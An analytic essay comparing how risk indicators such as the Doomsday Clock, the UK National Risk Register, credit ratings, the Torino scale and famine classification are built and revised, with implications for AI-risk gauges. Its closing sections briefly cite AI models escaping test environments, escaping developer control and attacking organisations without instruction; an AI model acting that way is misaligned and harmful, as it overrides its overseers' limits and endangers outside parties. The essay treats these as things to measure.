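A median forecast date can also move later without forecasters becoming less confident in AI. Suppose they think the event has a constant 25% chance of happening each year. The median wait is then about 2.4 years. If a year passes without the event, the median wait is still the same, so the date moves one year later even though the estimated yearly chance hasn't changed. If the median date stays fixed as time passes, forecasters must now think the event is more likely in any given year. The direction of the Metaculus move is therefore weak evidence by itself of whether its users had become more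 sceptical.

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought people were right to move their forecasts earlier after METR's report, but that many were only making a change they should have made months before. He put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and warned against treating 2027 as the baseline. Earlier, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra had written that her 14 January predictions about software engineering in 2026 seemed "much too conservative" by the following month.

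None of these dates is an estimate of risk. To get from one to the other, a forecaster also needs the chance that the arrival leads to catastrophe:

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(arrival by that date) × P(catastrophe by that date, given arrival)

Suppose new evidence raises the chance that advanced AI arrives by 2030 from 20% to 60%, and the chance that it arrives by 2100 from 95% to 98%. If its arrival carries a 10% chance of catastrophe soon afterwards, the risk of catastrophe by 2030 triples, from 2% to 6%, but the risk by 2100 rises only from 9.5% to 9.8%. A survey that asks about 2100 could therefore correctly show almost no change after alarming new evidence.

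This assumes that the 10% stays the same. If earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare and so raises the chance of catastrophe to 15%, the risk by 2100 becomes 14.7%, and most of the increase comes from the lost preparation time. How much METR's report should change a long-run risk estimate therefore depends on how much safer the world would have become during the extra years. Hardly anyone who revised their dates in November gave a figure for that.

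### Whether faster progress means greater danger

AI can become more capable without the danger rising if safeguards and policy improve at the same time. Some of them improved in 2026. Anthropic said it would give six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI stopped some of its training when its safeguards seemed inadequate, and US states were slowly introducing requirements for independent audits. A board that weighed these improvements against the July attack could reasonably leave its reading unchanged.

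Safeguards would have to improve very quickly to keep pace, though. If the danger from unprotected models doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. If safeguards stop half of the potential disasters at the start, they must stop about 94% by the end of the year, and more than 99% a year later, to keep the overall risk constant. The danger may grow much more slowly, because a model that can work on a task for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. But people who rely on safeguards to offset faster progress need some estimate of how fast the danger is growing and how fast safeguards are improving, and the published indicators don't include one.

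The evidence on policy was mixed. The companies still controlled the evaluators' access, and the president opposed slowing down. Tang argues that voluntary pledges are fragile because a company that stops first risks falling behind the others. But the public agreement among rival chief executives in September was unusual and might make a binding agreement easier to reach.

Sceptics also doubt that more capable AI will cause catastrophe at all. GZERO Media expects AI to cause panic and perhaps loss of life, but not the end of civilisation. It also suspects that making products sound all-powerful benefits companies that are preparing to go public. That financial motive is real, but it can't explain why Coxon resigned or show whether the warnings are true. Mother Jones reports a more specific doubt, that recent progress has depended on huge increases in money and computing power that may not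 continue. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

If these arguments hold, the Clock's 85 seconds could still be right at the end of 2026, even though the Board had no occasion to revise it after the July attack. OpenAI's pauses show why an outsider can't easily tell whether it is. A two-week pause lowers the danger while it lasts, but a yearly indicator loses little by ignoring it. The January 2027 setting should depend on whether OpenAI's new safeguards will hold when training resumes, and the Board will need evidence from inside the company to judge that.

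## How other risk indices are built and revised

Unlike the Bulletin and IMD, credit rating agencies and asteroid trackers can find out whether their readings were accurate, because companies default on their debts every year and astronomers usually learn within weeks that a worrying asteroid will miss the Earth. Both have also had to decide how often to revise a reading and how much of their method to publish, as have governments that warn of terrorism and publishers of broader lists of dangers.

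### A yearly survey of leaders and experts

Each January the World Economic Forum publishes a ranking of 33 global risks. The *Global Risks Report 2026* uses a survey of people in business, universities, government and charities, conducted between 12 August and 22 September 2025. The Forum received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302 after removing duplicates and anyone who spent less than two minutes on the survey. By comparison, the median nuclear specialist in the 2024 survey spent about seven and a half hours. People in business made up 38% of the Forum's sample, and since everyone could rate all 33 risks, most ratings must have come from people with no special knowledge of the risk in question.

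Respondents rated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten. The Forum ranked the risks by their average rating. In a separate question, each respondent chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

| Risk | Chose it as the likeliest crisis of 2026 | Severity rank, two years | Severity rank, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict between states | 14% | 5th | 12th |
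| Adverse outcomes of AI | 4% | 30th | 5th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 1% | 28th | 20th |

AI had the largest rise in rank between the two periods. But it also ranked eighth among the most likely crises of 2026, with 4% of the votes, which is hard to reconcile with its 30th place for severity over two years. Only about 50 people voted for AI, while the severity average includes everyone who rated the risk, so a worried minority could explain the difference. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see the dangers of AI as distant, or as part of other risks such as war and disinformation. Because the two ranks differ so much, people can cite the survey either for or against the claim that AI is an urgent danger.

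The phrase "likely impact" also leaves respondents to decide how to treat probability. A person who thinks a nuclear attack would kill millions but almost certainly won't happen by 2028 could reasonably answer 2 or 7. So the 28th-place ranking for weapons can't be compared with a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2045.

Another question in the survey is more useful for tracking catastrophic risk. The Forum asked respondents for their general outlook, and 8% chose "stormy", meaning that global catastrophes are looming, for the next two years and 19% for the next ten. The share expecting either a stormy or a turbulent two years rose by 14 percentage points from the previous survey, to 50%, while the ten-year share fell by five points, to 57%. Respondents had become more worried about the next two years but slightly less worried about the next ten, which a single clock setting could not have shown.

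The Forum published these answers on 14 January 2026, 16 weeks after it stopped collecting them. The rankings seem to follow recent experience, as they did with Covid-19. In the January 2020 edition, infectious diseases came tenth for impact and weren't among the ten most likely risks. A year later they came first for impact, and in the 2026 edition they ranked 27th for the next two years. The chance of a new pandemic surely changed much less than these rankings did. The Forum says the report "does not offer predictions", but it can still serve as a record of what influential people worry about each autumn.

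### A register of defined scenarios

The UK government asks much narrower questions. Its National Risk Register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document that ministries and local emergency planners use. A government department is responsible for each risk and describes its "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones. The department then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two if it would be a deliberate act.

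The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these chances in five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Departments also score the harm on seven dimensions, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services, and combine the scores into an impact level from 1 to 5. Panels of specialists challenge the results. Each panel has an independent chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), whereas most AI companies have no equivalent arrangement for their own ratings.

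One entry, the Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, describes a state that wrongly believes an attack is coming and launches a nuclear strike. The worst-case scenario is a limited nuclear conflict between two states, followed by famine. The chance of this appears to be in the 5–25% band in the 2025 edition and in the 1–5% band in the 2026 edition. Spread over five years, the higher band is about 1–5.6% a year and the lower one about 0.2–1%. If officials instead apply the two-year period to this entry, the yearly figures are about two and a half times as high.

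If the change is real, British officials lowered their estimate in the same year that the Bulletin set its Clock closer to midnight than ever. The two assessments don't necessarily conflict, because the register's scenario leaves out deliberate nuclear war and any war involving the UK. The size of the fall is unknown, because the estimate would change band whether it fell from 5.1% to 4.9% or from 24% to 2%. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists nuclear miscalculation among the country's most significant risks but doesn't explain the lower band.

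In 2025, a nuclear war abroad scored 4 out of 5 for impact, the same as river flooding, because departments mainly count harm within the UK. Any event that kills more than 1,000 people gets the top score for deaths, so 2,000 deaths and 10 million score the same. This is sensible for planning hospital beds, but a register of global catastrophes would need several levels above that.

### From a two-year cycle to rolling revision

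The assessment behind the register used to follow a fixed timetable, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review the Cabinet Office commissioned in January 2021, calls it "biennial". Publication added to the delay. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the register published in August 2023 used an assessment that officials had completed in 2022.

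UK officials switched to what they call a dynamic process for assessing risks sometime between December 2022 and December 2023, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Framework* (2023). They can now reassess a risk whenever events or better evidence call for it. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK government (2025) said it made the change to keep pace with rapidly changing global risks. Professional Security's *What experts say about risks* quotes a government announcement that officials now update risks "several times a year".

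The public sees much less of this rolling revision, and the UK government promises new editions of its register only "at appropriate intervals" rather than on a set timetable. The first register to use the new process came out in January 2025, and the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) followed 18 months later, on 14 July. That gap is shorter than the three years between the 2017, 2020 and 2023 editions, but longer than the gap between Doomsday Clock updates.

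The register publishes a list of its changes. The 2025 edition lists 11 changes since August 2023, only three of which altered a score. Officials lowered the likelihood of conventional attacks on infrastructure, raised the likelihood of disruption to oil trade routes, and raised the impact of African swine fever. The 2026 edition added seven risks. The government also removed disruption to Russian gas supplies from the register because the UK had reduced its dependence on them, according to Defence Online (2026).

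Officials also raised the impact rating for a loss of drinking water to the highest level, explaining that further analysis had revealed worse effects on essential services than they had expected. The water supply hadn't necessarily become more fragile. The explanation lets readers distinguish a change in the world from a change in what analysts know, which they usually can't do when the Bulletin moves the Clock's hands.

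The UK government revises its risk register on a rolling basis and uses it to plan over two to five years. To guide nearer-term preparations, the Cabinet Office's crisis unit, known as COBR, continuously monitors risks over the coming six months.

A precise scenario lets people check a score, but planners may prepare for that scenario and forget the wider danger it represents. The register's record on Covid-19 showed this weakness, though it was better than the Forum's. Officials had long treated a pandemic as one of the country's most serious risks, but their worst case was an influenza-like illness, and they assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. They have since added other scenarios and now consider all five routes by which diseases spread.

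AI has no likelihood score. The government treats it as a chronic risk, one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and analyses it separately because it thinks probabilities work less well for such problems. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the science department's own AI risk register includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The chronic label suits disinformation or the loss of jobs much better than an incident such as the July attack on Hugging Face, which began on a particular day and needed an emergency response. A department could describe a worst case of that kind and estimate its chance over two years, as it already does for cyber attacks on hospitals.

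### Terrorism alerts that never reached green

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government created an alert system with five colours. Green meant a low risk of terrorist attack, and the risk rose through blue, yellow, orange and red. Officials could change the colour for the whole country or for one industry whenever intelligence changed.

In practice, officials mostly used the middle of the scale. The national level began at yellow in March 2002, rose to orange several times, and never fell to blue or green. Officials used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there broke up a plot to bomb airliners. Air travel then stayed at orange until the government abolished the system in 2011. For more than four years, passengers heard that the threat was high but got no new information about what it was or what they should do.

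Officials had good reason not to lower the level, because anyone who did so just before an attack would face much harsher criticism than someone who left it too high for a year. The absence of attacks didn't show that the level was too high, since the extra police might have deterred them. But a constant warning gives people no reason to behave differently from one day to the next. In 2009 a task force set up by the homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, found that the public had little confidence in the colours.

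The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the color-coded US threat levels in April 2011. It has no permanent level. Officials issue an alert when they have credible information about a threat. They describe the threat as far as they can, recommend what people should do, and set a date on which the alert expires unless they extend it.

This ended the permanent warning, but the criteria for an alert were so strict that officials had not issued any by the end of 2015. They then added a third type of notice, the bulletin, for general trends that don't involve a specific plot, and repeatedly renewed bulletins. The American experience suggests that an expiry date helps only if the publisher is willing to let a warning lapse.

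British officials have lowered terrorism threat levels more easily. In 2017 the highest level, "critical", meant that they expected an attack imminently. They raised the level to critical after the Manchester Arena bombing that May and lowered it four days later, once police had arrested several suspects. Because "critical" referred only to an imminent attack, while midnight on the Doomsday Clock has no such time limit, officials could lower the level without claiming that terrorism had become a minor threat.

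### Credit ratings and the price of stability

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. The big agencies, such as Moody's and S&P, try to rate "through the cycle", which means a company should keep its grade in an ordinary recession if it will probably recover. Other measures follow current conditions. The price of insurance against a company's default, for example, changes daily.

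Investors have practical reasons to want stable credit ratings. Many funds must sell a bond if its rating drops below a certain grade. If agencies downgraded companies in every market scare, these funds would have to sell when prices were low and might buy the same bonds back months later.

The drawback is that credit ratings can be slow to reflect a company's risk. The main agencies rated the energy company Enron as safe enough for cautious funds until 28 November 2001, four days before it filed for bankruptcy, although its bonds were already trading at prices typical of much riskier companies. Enron was an extreme case because its managers had hidden its debts, but ratings also lag in ordinary cases. In a 2004 study, John Hull, Mirela Predescu and Alan White found that the price of insurance against a company's default tended to rise before the agencies announced bad news about the company.

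In *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability* (2004), Edward Altman and Herbert Rijken compared credit ratings with a statistical model's predictions of default to find out why the ratings are stable. The agencies' focus on the long run explained only part of the stability. Their caution about changing a rating mattered more. They waited until the gap between the current rating and the one the model predicted had passed a threshold, and then closed only part of the gap.

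Suppose a company's true credit quality falls by one grade every six months for two years. The rating agency acts only when the gap between the rating and the true quality reaches two grades, and then closes half of it. It does nothing at six months, then lowers the rating by one grade at 12, 18 and 24 months. After two years, the company's credit quality has fallen by four grades but its rating has fallen by only three. After the first downgrade, a well-informed observer would expect another. But if the company had slipped by one grade and then recovered, its rating would not have changed.

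A board that dislikes large moves could also spread one reassessment over several January announcements, producing a run like the Clock's eight successive steps towards midnight. Nobody can test whether this happened with the Clock, because no model gives the setting it should have.

Rating agencies partly make up for their slowness by publishing a second signal. An "outlook" indicates which way a rating may move over the next six months to two years, and a watch listing means the agency expects to decide soon, often within 90 days. When the Bulletin's Board kept the Clock at 100 seconds in March 2022, it could have added a negative outlook, which would have given readers more information than the unchanged setting alone.

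Investors can convert a credit grade into a probability of default because the rating agencies have graded thousands of companies for decades and publish the share in each grade that later defaulted. If 2% of companies with a certain grade defaulted within five years, 2% is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that another company with that grade will default within five years.

Despite this record, before 2008 the agencies gave their top grade to many securities of a new kind, made from American home loans, and large numbers of these later failed. The agencies had learned little from their long experience with companies about what would happen when house prices fell across the whole country. The banks that created the securities also paid for the ratings and could take their business to an agency that gave higher grades. AI developers that rate their own models have a similar conflict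 of interest.

### Scales that an outsider can check

Astronomers use the Torino scale to rate the danger from an asteroid that might hit Earth in the next 100 years. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of a collision with its energy. Level 3 requires at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Level 10 means that a collision is certain and would threaten civilisation. Anyone with the telescope observations can calculate the orbit and check the level.

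Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024 and placed it at level 3 on the Torino scale a month later. The estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 rose to 3.1% on 18 February 2025. Within a week, new observations had reduced that estimate to almost zero, and the asteroid was at level 0.

It is normal for the estimated chance of an asteroid impact to rise and then suddenly collapse when the asteroid is going to miss. For example, astronomers might know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere on a line 1.27 million kilometres long that includes the Earth. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if every point on the line is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1%. New observations then shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. There is about a 31% chance that the Earth is still on the line, in which case the chance of a collision rises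 to 3.2%. Otherwise it falls to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes still average 1%, as they should if the forecaster revises correctly.

The alarm over 2024 YR4 did not mean the method was faulty, even though the asteroid will miss the Earth. We can trust the scale without having seen a catastrophic impact, because astronomers can check their predictions on the huge number of objects that never come near the Earth, and the same physics governs any object that might hit it.

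Famine analysts measure a disaster that is already under way. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC, which UN agencies, governments and charities run together, has five phases. To classify an area as being in famine, its analysts normally require all three of the following:

- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished.
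- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger, or from hunger combined with disease.

A committee of independent specialists reviews the evidence before the IPC confirms a famine. Because its famine thresholds are public, a critic has to dispute a particular measurement. When the IPC confirmed famine in part of Gaza in August 2025, the Israeli government rejected the finding and objected to how analysts had measured malnutrition. Readers could look up the measure and judge the objection. In December, after a ceasefire and larger food deliveries, the IPC no longer classified any area of Gaza as in famine.

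Such firm evidence comes only after many people have died. In a district of 500,000 people, the third threshold is 100 deaths a day. By common estimates, about half of the deaths in the Somali famine of 2011 occurred before the UN declared it in July. The IPC therefore also publishes projections for the coming months, which depend more on judgement. War can also keep surveyors out of the worst areas, so an area may lack a classification only because nobody could collect the data.

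### Which features could carry over

The table compares these designs with the Clock, IMD's clock and the expert surveys.

| Indicator | Published rule | Stated probability | Revision | Ability to fall | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Risks Report | Yes, an average of ratings | No | Yearly | Ranks and scores often fall | None against events |
| National Risk Register | Scales and bands; departments judge the scores | Yes, in bands | Rolling inside government; latest public editions 18 months apart | Scores fall and entries leave | Partial, since much of the evidence is secret |
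| US colour alerts, 2002–2011 | General descriptions only | No | When intelligence changed | Never below yellow nationally | None |
| Credit ratings | Published methods; a committee decides | No, but default records supply one | When an agency sees a lasting change | Risk grades improve as well as worsen | Default rates for each grade |
| Torino scale | Yes | Yes, from the orbit | With new observations | Usually falls to zero | Anyone can recalculate the orbit |
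| IPC famine scale | Yes | No | With new surveys | Yes, when conditions improve | Yes, where surveyors have access |
| Doomsday Clock | No | No | Every January | Eight moves away from midnight, the last in 2010 | None |
| IMD's AI Safety Clock | Three abilities, no formula | No | When IMD decides | No move away from midnight so far | None |
| Expert surveys | Usually the median answer | Yes | When someone repeats the survey | Yes, though panels and questions change | Only on questions that resolve soon |

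The easiest improvements don't depend on frequent disasters or new measurements. The Bulletin could publish a list of changes like the one in the UK register, separating new dangers from new knowledge about old ones. IMD could attach an expiry date to any move it makes in response to a single event. Either could add an outlook between full reviews. These steps would show readers why a reading had moved and whether anyone had checked it recently, though they would not make it more accurate.

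Indicators for nuclear war and AI catastrophe could also use defined scenarios, though this would take more work. A panel could give separate bands for a nuclear detonation in war, a war with 10 million dead, and an AI system that escapes its developer's control for a month. The bands would still come from judgement, and for the worst scenarios nobody could check them against a record. But readers would at least know which event the panel had in mind and over what period.

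Translating credit grades into default rates requires thousands of cases, so the same method can't be used for catastrophes, but it might work for smaller events. If AI developers reported every time a model broke out of a test environment, a few years of reports could show whether models at a higher capability level did so more often. The reports would not show how often an escape leads to something much worse.

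Some factors in nuclear risk can be measured physically. Inspectors can count missiles and satellites can watch test sites, so a publisher could tie a risk level to the number of deployed warheads or to the first explosive test by a major power since the 1990s. Some factors in AI risk can be measured too, such as the share of test runs in which a model attacks a target it was told to leave alone. A rule that raised the level whenever a model attacked an outside organisation without being told to would have raised an AI indicator in July 2026 without a meeting.

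Warhead counts and AI test results measure disaster less directly than the data famine analysts use. Malnutrition and deaths are the famine itself, while the number of warheads is only one influence on the chance of war, and a model that never attacks anything in tests may behave differently elsewhere. Asteroid trackers also measure something other than the disaster, but they can use a tested theory to calculate the chance of a collision in 2032 from today's observations. No comparable theory connects warhead counts to nuclear war or test results to loss of control, so a publisher could make a scale based on them fully checkable and still set the wrong level.
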